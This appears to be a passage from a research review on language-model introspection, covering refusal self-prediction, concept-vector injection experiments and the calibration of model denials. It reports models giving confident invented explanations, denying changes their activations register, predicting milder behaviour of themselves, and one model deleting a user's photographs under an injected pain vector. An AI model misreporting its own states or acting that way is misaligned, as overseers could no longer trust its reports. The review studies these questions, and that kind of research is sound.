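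The results also depend on what counts as a refusal. Models often decline part of a request and offer something else instead. When Gondil counted only full refusals, GPT-5.2's accuracy dropped from 88.9% to 56.8%, and the Claude models lost at least 15 points, while Llama barely changed. Under this stricter count, at most 65% of GPT-5.2's top-confidence predictions could have been right, even if all its lower-rated predictions were wrong. Llama also overtakes GPT-5.2, which makes it hard to accept Gondil's claim that the main findings hold under both definitions. The models had to say whether they would "refuse to answer" without being told whether a partial answer counted as a refusal, so some of their apparent errors may come from defining the word differently.

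### How much the request gives away

A model could predict its refusals well just from how harmful a request sounds. Gondil gives refusal rates of 0.3% for level 3 requests and 57% for level 4. If models always answered levels 1 and 2 and always refused level 5, a rule that predicts refusal only for levels 4 and 5 would be right about 93% of the time. This rule uses no information about any particular model, yet its accuracy would equal Sonnet 4's and exceed that of GPT-5.2 and Llama. The comparison is rough because Gondil does not give the rates for each model.

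The errors fit this explanation too. In 60 of its 63 wrong predictions, Sonnet 4 predicted a refusal that did not happen. Its error rate was highest at level 4, where requests sound harmful but models often answer them. The model's own rating of how harmful a request was predicted errors better than any other feature Gondil examined, though the correlation was only 0.27.

*I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (2023) trained simple text classifiers to predict, from the text of a question, whether ChatGPT would refuse to answer it. The best classifier was 75.9% accurate. Questions that began "what are" were likely to get an answer. That score can't be compared with Gondil's because the requests were different, and a current language model would presumably be a much better outside predictor than a small classifier from 2023.

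Models describe their refusals less accurately when they don't see the particular request. In *Do LLMs Follow Their Own Rules?*, Mittal (2026) asked four models to state their safety rules for 45 categories of harm, then tested whether they followed them. The average share of responses that matched the stated rules ranged from 0.25 for Llama 3.3 70B to 0.80 for OpenAI's o4-mini. The Llama model claimed it would refuse every request in 36 categories, but often complied. The larger Llama in Gondil's study also wrongly predicted that it would refuse, although many of Mittal's test prompts were rewordings that made all four models less likely to refuse.

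Mittal left 13 of o4-mini's 45 stated rules out of the model's score because they were too vague to test. The model's consistency may therefore be high partly because its rules were vague where definite ones would have been wrong. Without scores for the excluded categories, we can't tell whether vagueness was a sign that a rule was unreliable.

### Comparing self-prediction with prediction by another model

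Gondil did not have another model predict the refusals, so the study cannot show whether the predictions, or the confidence in them, relied on the model's privileged access to its own state. Kadavath and colleagues did make such a comparison for trivia questions, training a second model to predict which ones the first would get right.

Binder and colleagues introduced a strong version of this comparison in 2024. They fine-tuned one model (trained it further on a narrow set of examples) to predict properties of its own responses to hypothetical prompts, and fine-tuned a second model to predict the first model's responses. The first model predicted its own behaviour better than the second did, which they took as evidence of privileged access. Gondil also credits them with showing that such self-predictions can be calibrated. However, their self-predicting models had been trained on records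 of their own behaviour, whereas Gondil used models as their developers released them.

Later researchers disputed the interpretation more than the result. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) pointed out that the models needed fine-tuning before they showed strong signs of introspection. It also argued that any comparison must control for similarity between models, because a model predicts similar models better than dissimilar ones and is most similar to itself. With this control, the study found no further advantage for self-prediction.

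In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey accepts that models predict themselves better than they predict others, and attributes this to each model's access to its own learned concepts. On this view, the advantage does not show that a model is aware of its own processing. Singh and colleagues similarly note that the model may just simulate its response. A model that reads a request to predict its reaction probably repeats much of the computation that would lead it to refuse. It could then predict the refusal accurately without observing anything about itself, as someone might predict whether they would laugh at a joke by hearing it.

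Attempts to repeat the comparison have had mixed results. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to predict whether a given edit to a prompt would change a response. Each model learned from data about itself and, in a separate run, from the same kind of data about the other. Each model predicted the other's behaviour as well as the other predicted its own. Karvonen and colleagues also describe mixed results from earlier studies in which researchers planted a hint in the prompt and asked whether it affected the answer. In that setting, they say, Binder and colleagues found no privileged access, while another group did.

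*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), however, found that a model's explanations of its own behaviour helped others predict that behaviour more than explanations from other model families did, even when those other models were stronger. Part of this advantage could come from a model seeing its own written reasoning, but the Gemma 3 models, which do not write out such reasoning, also had the advantage. The comparison used models from other families, so it does not fully answer the objection about similarity.

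The broadest test so far suggests that models predict their own behaviour more from general knowledge than from self-knowledge. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, asked 12 models to predict how often they would behave in certain ways, such as abandoning a correct answer when a user objected. Even when the models saw the exact test questions, their predictions correlated only weakly with their behaviour (0.24). Their answers about "capable AI agents in general" predicted their behaviour about as well (0.28), and the average of other models' predictions about themselves did so better (0.35). Each model's answers fitted its own behaviour hardly better than they fitted other models' behaviour (0.27 against 0.25). Naming the model as the subject consistently made it predict less harmful behaviour.

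These findings may not fully apply to refusals. Blandfort and Pawar asked about rates across many situations, and they suggest that a model never represents such a rate while it processes a single prompt. But when a model reads a particular request, it computes something close to the decision whether to refuse. Predicting refusals is therefore a more favourable case for self-knowledge than most of theirs, which makes the missing comparison in Gondil's study more regrettable.

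Gondil's data could supply much of this evidence without new experiments. All four models predicted their responses to the same 300 requests, so each model's predictions could be scored against the other three models' refusals, as Blandfort and Pawar did with their own data. Requests on which the models behaved differently would be the most informative. If GPT-5.2's predictions about itself matched Sonnet 4.5's refusals as well as Sonnet 4.5's own predictions did, the request alone would explain Sonnet 4.5's accuracy.

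The same check would work for the confidence ratings. Sonnet 4.5 may give a lower rating because the request would look borderline to any reader. If so, another model's confidence ratings would identify Sonnet 4.5's errors equally well. Sonnet 4.5's ratings would still help a developer decide which predictions to check, but because they would be based on judging the request, they would not help with reports about states that the text doesn't reveal.

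## Claude models asked to notice injected concepts

Anyone reading a request for something harmful can roughly predict how a model will respond, but a vector added to the model's activations leaves no trace in the prompt, so a model that correctly reports the change can't have guessed it from the question. Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, relied on this in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, first published in October 2025 and reissued in January 2026. The study covered nine publicly released Claude models, the newest being Claude Opus 4.1.

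### How the experiment works

To make a vector for a concept such as dust, Lindsey gives the model the prompt "Tell me about dust" and records its activations at one layer, just before the reply begins. The same prompt with 100 other words gives 100 more recordings. Subtracting their average removes what all such requests have in common:

v(dust) = h(dust) − (1/100) × Σ h(other word)

Here h stands for the recorded activations. Lindsey then adds the vector to the model's activations at the same layer in a different conversation:

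h′ = h + s × v(dust)

Lindsey set the injection strength, s, to 1, 2, 4 or 8. The injection starts just before the question and continues throughout the model's reply.

In this second conversation, the user claims to be a researcher who can inject "thoughts" into the model's mind, and says they will do so on half the trials. The user then asks whether the model detects an injected thought and, if so, what it is about.

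Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, judged the replies. A reply counted as a success only if it met four conditions:

- It said that the model noticed an injected thought.
- It correctly identified the concept, or something closely related.
- It claimed to notice the thought before mentioning the concept.
- It was coherent, without garbled text or hallucinations.

The order matters because an injected vector tends to make a model talk about the concept. A model could write several sentences about dust, read them back and conclude that someone had injected dust. If it claims to notice something before it has written anything about dust, it can't have based that claim on its own text.

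Lindsey ran 50 trials at each setting. At the best layer and strength, Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of them, or about 10 trials, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 11% to 33%. Choosing the best of many settings also tends to inflate the result, but the inflation was probably small, because a variant of the prompt gave 18% on another 50 trials. On 100 sham trials, none of the released models claimed to detect anything.

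Lindsey used the variant to test a simpler explanation, that the vector just makes the model more likely to talk about dust and claiming to detect an injected thought is an easy way to do so. In the variant, the prompt let the model talk about any concept if it detected nothing, so it could mention dust without claiming detection. The similar success rate counts against this explanation.

### What success depends on

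Opus 4.1 did best when Lindsey injected the concept about two-thirds of the way through the model's layers, at strength 2 or 4. Anthropic's *Signs of introspection in large language models* (2025), a summary for general readers, calls this a "sweet spot". The model usually reported nothing when the injection was weaker, and the concept dominated its replies when the injection was stronger. After a strong injection of "vegetables", it answered that fruits and vegetables were good for it.

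The model missed some concepts at injection strengths that were sufficient for others, so strength does not explain every failure. It was best at noticing abstract nouns such as "justice" and "betrayal", but it also had some success with concrete nouns, verbs, countries and famous people.

The model sometimes noticed vectors with no known meaning too. It noticed no random vectors until they were as large as a concept vector at strength 8, and then only 9 in 100. It noticed reversed concept vectors (the original multiplied by −1) about as often as ordinary ones at strength 4. In both cases, the model named apparently unrelated things, including "mirror", "home" and "Pennsylvania". Lindsey suspects that it made these up, although it may still have detected a change.

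A reply of this kind makes two introspective claims, that something changed and what the change was. The first can deserve high confidence even when the second deserves almost none. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) examines this difference in other models.

The false positive rate depends heavily on post-training. Lindsey tested unreleased "helpful-only" versions of the Claude models, which Anthropic had trained not to refuse requests, and some of them often claimed to detect thoughts on sham trials. Models without any post-training also had fairly high false positive rates, and none detected concepts more often than they raised false alarms. The released models' perfect record on sham trials may therefore partly reflect a general reluctance to claim detection, since a model that always answers no never raises a false alarm. Some older Claude models were reluctant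 to take part in introspective exercises. As *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) points out, Lindsey did not investigate the underlying mechanisms, so the study can't show why a model denies a change that is present.

The wording of the question also matters. When Lindsey asked only "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", without explaining the experiment, Opus 4.1 said yes on 20% of trials with no injection and 42% of trials with one. Only 2 of the 50 replies with an injection suggested that the model had noticed the concept. In one, after an injection of "amphitheaters", it described grand concert halls or amphitheaters within its processing.

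Injected vectors might also make a model more likely to say yes to anything. To check this, Lindsey injected the same vectors while asking 20 unrelated questions whose answer is no, such as whether humans can breathe underwater unaided. The model did not say yes more often. This check could miss a slight bias towards yes, because the answers are so obvious.

### What a calibrated model would say

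Suppose Opus 4.1 detects 20% of injections and never raises a false alarm. In 100 trials, half of them with an injection, it would correctly say yes 10 times, correctly say no 50 times, and wrongly say no 40 times. This is a simplification, because Lindsey's 20% includes only replies that also identified the concept, so the model may have said yes more often.

Every yes would be right, but only 50 of the 90 no answers would be, or about 56%. Even if the model's true rate of saying yes to injections were 30%, only 59% of its no answers would be right. A calibrated model would be certain when it said yes and only slightly more than 50% confident when it said no.

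All 40 errors are denials, so a useful flag would have to pick out the doubtful denials. Calibration alone doesn't achieve this. A model that attached 100% confidence to every yes and 56% to every no would be perfectly calibrated, but its AUROC would be only 0.58:

AUROC = 10/60 + ½ × 50/60 = 0.58

The 10 correct positive reports rank above every error, but the 50 correct denials tie with the 40 wrong ones because every denial carries the same standing disclaimer.

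To do better, the model would need to be less confident when it wrongly denies an injection than when it correctly denies one. An injected concept might affect the model too weakly to change its answer to yes but still lower its confidence in answering no.

The table applies the formulas given earlier to Lindsey's figures, including cases where changes are rare.

| Question | Share of trials with a change | Detection rate | False positive rate | Chance a yes is right | Chance a no is right |
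|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Do you detect an injected thought?" | 50% | 20% | 0% | 100% | 56% |
| Same question | 50% | 20% | 3% | 87% | 55% |
| Same question | 1% | 20% | 0% | 100% | 99.2% |
| Same question | 1% | 20% | 3% | 6% | 99.2% |
| "Are you experiencing anything unusual?" | 50% | 42% | 20% | 68% | 58% |

The table includes rows with a 3% false positive rate because seeing no false alarms in 100 sham trials does not rule out a rate that high. The difference between 0% and 3% matters little when half the trials contain a change, but it matters a lot when changes are rare, because false alarms can then far outnumber correct detections.

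If one trial in 100 contains a change, Lindsey's data are therefore compatible with a "yes" being correct anywhere from 6% to 100% of the time. Narrowing this range would take many more sham trials. About 3,000 with no false positives would put the false positive rate below roughly 0.1%, and a "yes" would then be correct at least two-thirds of the time.

Anthropic suggests that even unreliable introspection could help a model recognise that it has been jailbroken, meaning that a user has tricked it into ignoring its rules. Most conversations presumably contain no jailbreak, so even if a model could detect jailbreaks as well as Opus 4.1 detects injected concepts, the value of its warnings would depend mainly on how often it raised false alarms in ordinary conversations. No one can estimate that rate from 100 sham trials with a single prompt.

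### Hedges in the transcripts

The models did not give numerical confidence in this experiment, but some of their replies contain verbal hedges. If Opus 4.1 hedged more when it was wrong, a reader could use the hedges to identify reports that are more likely to be wrong.

In four published transcripts, the model identified the injected concept correctly, but its confidence varied. After an injection of "dust", it reported a distinct sense of dust and concluded that it had detected "what seems to be an injected thought". With "constellations", it answered with an enthusiastic yes. With "poetry", it said it was unsure whether it had detected an injection or was merely primed to expect one. With "secrecy", it wondered whether the theme came from its own reflection on the task.

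The doubt about secrecy is reasonable, since a conversation about hidden thoughts might bring secrecy to mind anyway, but nothing in the prompt obviously suggests poetry.

The model also made a confident error after an injection of "ocean". It replied, "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." The mention of an ocean suggests that the injection influenced the reply, but the model expressed no doubt.

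Judging by the measured rates, Opus 4.1 hedged the wrong replies. It expressed doubt about two positive reports, though such reports were never wrong on sham trials, and it expressed no doubt about a denial, though denials would be right only about 56% of the time. If it hedged every positive report and never hedged a denial, treating hedged reports as less trustworthy would give an AUROC of 0.42, which is worse than chance. But it clearly doesn't hedge every positive report, and a few transcripts chosen as illustrations can't establish how often it does.

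Lindsey did not measure whether hedged answers were more likely to be wrong. The judging model was instructed to accept "I think I detect an injected thought" as a positive answer, so a hesitant success counted the same as a confident one.

Researchers could measure this from the existing replies. The most useful comparison would be between denials on injection trials, which are wrong, and denials on sham trials, which are correct, because the released models' detection errors were wrong denials. If the wrong denials contained more hedges, the model would be flagging some of its errors unprompted. Researchers would have to use the helpful-only models to study false claims of detection, since the released models made none on sham trials.

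Even if a model's hedges matched its accuracy, they might not come from introspection. Lindsey warns that researchers can check only whether the model detected an injection and identified the concept. When the model adds that a thought feels "overly intense", or claims an emotional response to it, it may be embellishing, perhaps because of how the researcher described the experiment. Its remarks about uncertainty may be embellishment too. A person told that a stranger might be planting thoughts in their mind could well wonder aloud whether they were imagining it, and a model may have learned to write such remarks without any sense of how reliable its answer is.

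In one transcript, the model withdrew a false denial. Lindsey injected "amphitheaters" at a later layer, and the model first denied detecting anything. It then wrote that its mental state felt like its typical "amphitheaters", noticed the odd word and changed its answer to yes. Lindsey counts this as a failure because the model could have inferred the injection from its own words. That makes sense in a test of introspection, but the reply is a success for someone who just wants wrong reports marked.

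### Confidence in invented explanations

Another of Lindsey's experiments suggests what might make a model doubt its reports. Lindsey showed the model a sentence, asked what word came to mind, and wrote an unrelated word as the model's reply, such as "bread" after a sentence about a crooked painting. When Lindsey then asked whether the model had meant to say that, it usually replied, correctly, that the word was an accident.

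Next, Lindsey injected the concept of bread into the model's activations while it read the original sentence. Opus 4.1 called the word an accident less often, and sometimes claimed to have chosen it. Injecting an unrelated concept, or injecting "bread" only after the word had appeared in the conversation, did not have this effect. Lindsey concludes that the model checks the word against its earlier activations, which contain information about what it was going to say. If so, the model makes these false claims because the injection changed the activations it checks, not because the check is faulty.

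The model also invented reasons for its supposed choice. In one reply that Anthropic recounts, it said it had been thinking of a short story in which "bread" came after the line about the painting. Lindsey describes two false explanations in more detail. The model recognised that one was bizarre and backed away from it, while the other was plausible enough for the model to assert confidently.

Two examples can't show how often this happens. But we would expect both if the model judged its explanations by how plausible they sounded. It would then catch absurd explanations but miss false ones that sound ordinary, such as Claude 3.5 Haiku's claim that it had carried the 1.

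In this experiment, injection worked best slightly more than halfway through the layers. Injecting at the layer that had worked best for detecting injected thoughts had no effect. This is the main evidence for Lindsey's view that different kinds of introspective report depend on different mechanisms.

### Later Claude models

Anthropic's original study did not include Claude Sonnet 4.5, and no one appears to have published detection and false positive rates on this test for a later Claude model. So we don't know whether newer models detect more injections, or whether their denials are more reliable.

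The closest follow-up is *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which used Sonnet 4.5. The researchers wrote the beginning of the model's reply, including the claim that it had detected an injected thought, and left the model to supply the concept. When they injected a concept while the model read the question, the model named it in most trials. This result isn't comparable to Opus 4.1's much lower 20%, because Sonnet 4.5 had no opportunity to deny detecting anything.

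Without an injection, Sonnet 4.5's most likely answer was "elephant". In Lindsey's study, "elephant" was also one of the two words the helpful-only version of Opus 4 named most often on sham trials. The content of a report can therefore indicate how far to trust it, since a report of an elephant is more likely to be a default answer than a report of lightning. Neither study tested whether models are less confident when they give a default answer.

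The follow-up also helps explain why a model might miss much of a change to its activations. The researchers made concept vectors in the same way as Lindsey, then split each into two parts. One part consisted of directions in the activations that make the model more likely to say particular words, now or later in the text. This part accounted for only 6 to 7% of the typical vector's variance, but injecting it led the model to name the concept nearly as often as injecting the word directions themselves. The remaining 93% or so rarely did, even at several times the strength. A model could therefore undergo a large change but be able to report only a small part of it, and its confidence when denying a change would need to allow for that.

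Outside researchers cannot settle these questions for Claude, because injecting a concept requires access to the model's activations, which they don't have. Shiller (2026), in *LLM Introspection*, repeated existing injection experiments on a wide range of models and called the overall results "fairly messy". Shiller thinks other factors can explain much of the apparent introspection in models that outsiders can study. The models most likely to introspect belong to companies that don't give outsiders access to activations, and Shiller argues that researchers inside those companies now need to show that their models are different.

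## Denials by models whose activations register the change

With open models, outside researchers can examine why a model wrongly denies a change. The change may leave no trace in the activations by the time the model answers, or the activations may still carry a trace that the answer doesn't reflect. Only in the second case would the model have a basis for giving a false denial less confidence than a true one.

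### The circuit behind a default "no"

In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues traced both denials and detections, mainly in Google's Gemma 3 27B. They used Lindsey's method to inject concepts at layer 37 of 62. At strength 4, Gemma claimed to detect an injected thought on about 38% of injection trials and none of the sham trials.

They used transcoders, separately trained approximations of parts of the model, to find out what happens between the injection and the answer. A transcoder breaks activations into many features, each of which tends to respond to a recognisable kind of text. They found two groups of features that mattered.

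Gate features, in layers 45 to 61, make the model more likely to answer "no". In ordinary text, the strongest one responds to words just before an emphatic "no". This feature is most active when nothing has been injected, and a strong injection lowers its activity whether the researchers add or subtract a concept vector.

The other group, evidence carriers, is most common in layer 38, immediately after the injection. Their activity rises with the strength of the injection. Some respond to content related to the concept, such as geological terms when the concept is granite, and others to generic content like interjections. Active evidence carriers suppress the gates that support the default "no", so the model can report a detection.

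The researchers tested this account by altering the features. When they reset up to 200 gates to their no-injection levels, detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%, although the injected vector was still present. When they copied the gates' suppressed levels into runs without an injection, Gemma falsely claimed to detect an injection in up to 25% of them. Neutralising the evidence carriers roughly doubled the activity of the strongest gate. No small group of carriers was decisive, and the researchers had to neutralise 441,000 of them to reduce detection from 38.6% to 13.8%.

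With the gates restored, Gemma denied about nine in ten injections. Yet when the researchers started its reply with a claim to have detected something, it still named the right concept 46% of the time, compared with 58% before. Much of the information about the concept therefore survived in conditions where the model would normally deny that anything had happened.

Lindsey checked whether injections make a model say "yes" to any question. In small models they seem to, and *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) attributes the whole rise in "yes" answers to a general shift towards affirmative answers, unrelated to the injected concept. In the larger models of *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, injection produced a "yes" to an absurd question at most 12 to 16% of the time, compared with 30 to 60% for the question about injected thoughts. In Gemma, neutralising the 200 features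 that push hardest towards "yes" made no measurable difference to detection. A general push towards "yes" may contribute, but it can't account for most of the effect in these models.

Transcoders only approximate a model, but a study of models' own components found a similar arrangement. Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, showed three smaller open models ten labelled words, injected a concept at one of them or at none, and asked for the label of the affected word or "none". They scored only the first word of the answer, so the model could not draw on its earlier output. They then looked for important attention heads, the components that carry information from one position in the text to another.

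A group of 32 heads in the middle layers influenced whether the model reported any change, while one or two heads in a later layer helped select the position. When the researchers reset the first group to the values it had without an injection, the models answered "none" much more often, even when the later heads were still supplying the location of the change. The models could therefore carry information about where a change was while denying that there was one.

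### Changes that Gemma misses

Macar and colleagues injected each of 500 concepts into Gemma 100 times and divided the concepts at a detection rate of 32%. Gemma detected 242 concepts at least that often and mostly missed the other 258. The threshold is somewhat arbitrary (it best separated the two groups by their vectors), but detection rates differed greatly between concepts. Gemma never detected 63 concepts and detected 55 at least 90% of the time.

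It was best at detecting concrete, distinctive concepts, such as garlic and thunderstorms. The concepts it never detected included abstract ones, such as irony and karma, but also concrete ones, such as pillows and silk. Claude Opus 4.1 did best with abstract nouns, so a developer could not use the concepts one model misses to decide which of another model's denials to distrust.

A concept that Gemma never reported could still affect the circuit. Gemma detected "trees" on 97% of trials and "monuments" on none, but neutralising the evidence carriers made the strongest gate more active in both cases. The carriers must therefore have responded to "monuments" and partly suppressed the gate, though not enough to change the answer. This is the clearest sign in Gemma that a model can deny a change its activations register. However, the strongest gate's activity correlated only weakly with detection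 across concepts (−0.23), so a flag based on that gate alone would probably be poor.

Zou and colleagues offer a partial explanation of why a model reports some changes and misses others of similar size. They injected concepts at the same strength and compared those that models located accurately with those that models located poorly. In the 32 heads, the main changes in what the heads read were only 8 to 22% larger for the accurate group, but the heads' search pattern matched those changes 20 to 80% more strongly. A model's failure to report a change is therefore weak evidence that the change was small.

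Gemma's denials sometimes contain a hint of the injected concept. After injections of "silk" and "irony", its replies both opened with a flat "no". In the "silk" reply, it said that everything felt like a normal, empty starting point for a conversation. In the "irony" reply, it said that it felt "a bit like a character in a philosophical joke". An outside reader who suspected an injection might pick out the second reply.

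Gemma detects 38% of injections and has no false alarms, so if half the trials contain an injection, its "no" is right about 62% of the time. The figure would be about 75% for the 242 concepts it detects more often and about 52% for the other 258. Gemma could use this difference only if its activations contained information about which kind of concept it might be missing.

### How post-training sets the default

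The default "no" comes from post-training. Before post-training, Gemma claimed to detect a thought on 42% of sham trials and about 40% of injection trials, so its claims did not indicate whether a thought had been injected. The strongest gate's usual pattern, high without an injection and low with one, was also much weaker in this version.

The researchers could date the change more closely in OLMo 3.1 32B, another open model, because its developers published versions from several stages of training. The original model produced many false positives, and so did the version trained to imitate good replies, which claimed detection more often without an injection than with one. False positives fell to nearly zero only after preference training, in which the model sees pairs of replies and learns to favour the better one. The detection rate also rose above the false positive rate at that stage,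 by about 10 percentage points.

The researchers then repeated the preference training under different conditions. Randomly swapping the better and worse replies removed the benefit, and reversing all of them made discrimination worse than before. The subject of the examples mattered much less, since training on mathematics, code or multilingual examples alone produced some discrimination. The model apparently learned when to say "no" to this question from examples about other things, and the researchers don't know how.

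The default also depends on details of the prompt. Gemma has a perfect record on sham trials numbered 1 to 10, but it reliably claims to detect apples when the prompt calls the trial "Trial 30". In the experiment by Zou and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B correctly answered "none" on 97% of trials without an injection when the labels were letters in alphabetical order, but on only 13% when they were digits in random order. If a developer calibrated a confidence score for "no" on one version of the question, the score could be badly wrong on another.

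Training models to refuse requests also seems to suppress true reports. When Macar and colleagues weakened Gemma's trained refusals, detection at strength 2 rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false positives rose from 0% to 7.3%.

| Version of Gemma 3 27B | Detection rate | False positive rate | Chance a yes is right (changes on half the trials) | Chance a no is right (changes on half the trials) | Chance a yes is right (changes on 1 trial in 100) |
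|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before post-training | about 40% | 42.3% | 49% | 49% | 1% |
| As released, strength 2 | 10.8% | 0% | 100% | 53% | 100% |
| Refusals weakened, strength 2 | 63.8% | 7.3% | 90% | 72% | 8% |

The last three columns are arithmetic from the published rates. When changes occur on half the trials, weakening refusals costs about 10 points of reliability for a "yes" and gains about 19 for a "no":

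P(change | yes) = 0.638 / (0.638 + 0.073) = 0.90

P(no change | no) = 0.927 / (0.927 + 0.362) = 0.72

If changes are rare, as in the last column, the trade looks much worse.

The altered model may have been no better than the released model at telling injection trials from sham trials. Its rates give a d′ of 1.8. A more cautious model with the same d′ that detected only 10.8% of injections would raise a false alarm about once in 850 sham trials, which is hard to distinguish from never. On the usual assumptions of signal detection theory, then, the released model could have had the same evidence but required much more of it before saying "yes". If so, many of its denials came when the evidence for a change was fairly strong, and a confidence rating based on that evidence, which the researchers did not ask for, could have marked them as doubtful.

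They also trained five open models on examples that affirm having internal states, or something that plays the same role. This usually improved detection and kept false positives near zero. Training on emotional language sharply increased false positives. Training the models to sound tentative, with phrases like "I think" and "perhaps", did not improve detection, so it may only add the same disclaimer to each of a model's denials.

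Removing a trained denial does not always make a model's reports more informative. In *All Quiet on the Neural Front*, Ferrara (2026) injected vectors for pain and other emotions into three open models while they carried out neutral tasks. Ferrara also tested one of the models, Qwen2.5-7B, with an add-on that other researchers had trained to stop it from denying feelings. Under one wording of the question, the model with the add-on said on at least 90% of trials that it noticed a pattern with no emotional character. It gave this answer equally often when nothing had been injected, so the answer was as uninformative as the denial.

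### A hidden signal in Qwen 32B

Gemma reports some injections. *Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues, 2026) studied Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open model from Alibaba that reports almost none by default.

The researchers injected a concept while the model read the first part of a conversation, then stopped the injection before asking the model about it. As a model reads, it stores intermediate results for each word and uses them when it processes later words. The injection could influence the answer only through these stored results. The text was the same with and without an injection, and the model wrote none of it, so it could not have inferred the injection from its own odd replies.

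The researchers supplied the words "The answer is" and measured the probability the model gave to "yes" as the next word. Across nine concepts, that probability averaged 0.2% without an injection and 0.3% with one. With ordinary sampling, the model would have answered "no" almost every time.

The researchers then read the same probability at earlier layers, using a method known as the logit lens. A language model has a final step that converts the last layer's activations into a probability for each possible next word. The logit lens applies this step to an earlier layer, as though the model had stopped there. At around layer 48 of 64, "yes" began to become more probable on injection trials than on sham trials. The gap was widest around layers 58 to 62, where "yes" approached 100% after an injection, and it shrank sharply in the last two or three layers. (The researchers call these middle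 layers, although they are in the model's last quarter.)

In a separate test, the model chose the injected concept from a numbered list. The researchers measured, in bits, how much its probabilities revealed about which of nine concepts had been injected, from 0 for nothing to 3.17 for perfect identification. With the plain prompt, the late layers still carried 0.61 bits, even though the model's yes-or-no answers were at chance.

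A suitable prompt brought some of this information into the answer. The researchers added a document explaining how a transformer (the type of network these models use) can draw on its earlier states and quoting the abstract of Lindsey's study. The probability of "yes" after an injection rose from 0.3% to 39.9%, while false positives rose by only 0.6 points, to 0.8%. If half the trials contain an injection, a "yes" given with the document is right 98% of the time and a "no" 62% of the time. Without the document, a "no" is right 50% of the time.

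This gain doesn't seem to depend on giving the model accurate information about introspection, although an earlier abstract of *Latent Introspection* credits it to that. The same document worked better when the rest of the prompt wrongly told the model that the researchers had retrained its weights. The model's accuracy, averaged between injection and sham trials, was 84% with that prompt and 70% with the truthful one. It also reached 84% when the researchers asked vaguely whether some concept seemed salient and padded the prompt with meaningless Latin filler.

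Other models reacted differently. Qwen2.5-72B reached 89% accuracy with the truthful prompt and the document, and did about as well with unrelated documents. In Llama 3.3 70B, the document reduced accuracy from 75% to 38%, because the model claimed an injection on 97% of sham trials. These figures imply that it said "yes" on only about 73% of the trials that did contain an injection.

### What the hidden signal might be

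The logit lens applies the output step to activations that the model has not finished processing. A high probability of "yes" at layer 60 may therefore be a crude first guess that the last layers correct, and it does not show that the model concluded "yes" and then concealed it. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues did not alter the late layers to see whether the model would then answer "yes". They suggest that post-training may have taught the model to suppress such claims. The findings in Gemma make this plausible, but nobody has shown that the same mechanism is at work in Qwen.

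The signal might also reflect general uncertainty. Injection barely changed the answers to questions with obvious answers, and random vectors of the same size had little effect. But on questions that people often get wrong, such as whether snakes have eyelids, injection raised the probability of "yes" by up to 26 points. With some prompts, this rise was larger than the rise for the question about injection. With the introspection document, the rise for the injection question was larger, at 39 points, so general uncertainty is unlikely to explain the whole signal.

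A model could identify an injected concept without representing that anyone had injected it. If the vector for "truth" leaves traces in the stored results, those traces could favour "truth" on a list. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept this, and claim only that the model's later processing can read the injected concept. Singh and colleagues found that four open models often reported an injection when the researchers had only used the prompt to steer them towards a concept. The models may therefore register that something is unusual without registering where it came from. Even so, a model that is unsure whether an oddity came from the prompt or from an injection has good reason not to deny an injection confidently.

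### From hidden signal to flag

When a model always denies that anything was injected, any signal that distinguishes injection trials from sham trials also distinguishes its wrong denials from its correct ones. In the starkest example, Ferrara's Qwen2.5-32B without the add-on reported no change in all 17,640 of its reports. Yet a linear probe on its activations just before each report distinguished five conditions (no injection, pain, sadness, fear and a random vector) with 97 to 99% accuracy. The same kind of probe was only 39 to 48% accurate when the model reread its altered answers without the vector. A developer with the first probe could have flagged nearly all the wrong denials, at least for the kinds of change it was trained on.

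As with the probes on factual answers, this doesn't show that the model itself uses the information. But the injected state did affect Qwen's behavior. In a separate task, Qwen deleted a user's photographs rather than switching on a lamp in 80% of trials with the pain vector, compared with 29% with the sadness vector. So a state can influence a model's choices and be readable in its activations without showing up in its reports.

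The probabilities measured by Pearson-Vogel and colleagues come closest to showing how confident a model is in its denials. If the probability that Qwen doesn't give to "yes" counts as confidence in "no", its average confidence with the plain prompt was 99.7% when a denial was wrong and 99.8% when it was right. With injections on half the trials, 50% confidence would have been justified. With the introspection document, average confidence in "no" fell to 60% on injection trials but stayed at 99% on sham trials, which is roughly the pattern needed for low confidence to identify wrong denials. These are averages over concepts, and some of the fall may come from concepts that the model now reports instead of denying. The averages therefore don't show how well confidence would separate right from wrong among the remaining denials.

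The same document had the opposite effect on Llama 3.3 70B, whose confidence in "no" became higher on injection trials (about 27%) than on sham trials (3%). A developer using such a prompt to expose doubtful denials would have to test it on each model with changes known to be present.

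## Models that notice a disturbance and misdescribe it

The sentence "I detect an injected thought about apples" contains three claims: something about the model's processing is unusual, someone altered its activations, and the alteration concerned apples. These claims can warrant very different levels of confidence. If a model assigned 60% confidence to the whole sentence, a reader could not tell which claim that figure applied to.

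### The names that models give

In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald repeated Lindsey's experiment with two of the largest open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. They injected 821 concepts, including Lindsey's original 50, at a range of layers and strengths. Qwen claimed to detect an injection in 53.9% of its coherent replies when the injection was at layer 30, but in only 3.6% when it was at layer 80. Llama's rate ranged from 31.7% at layer 30 to 4.3% at layer 70. Neither model raised a false alarm, but there were only 30 sham trials for Qwen and 50 for Llama, so their true false-alarm rates could be as high as about 10% and 6%.

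The models were much worse at naming the injected concept than at detecting the injection. Qwen named it correctly on at most 13.9% of trials, at layer 70, and Llama on at most 12.9%, at layer 30. Even at layer 30, Llama named the right concept in only about 41% of the trials where it claimed to detect a thought. If Llama were well calibrated, it would have been far more confident that there was an injection than that it had named the concept correctly.

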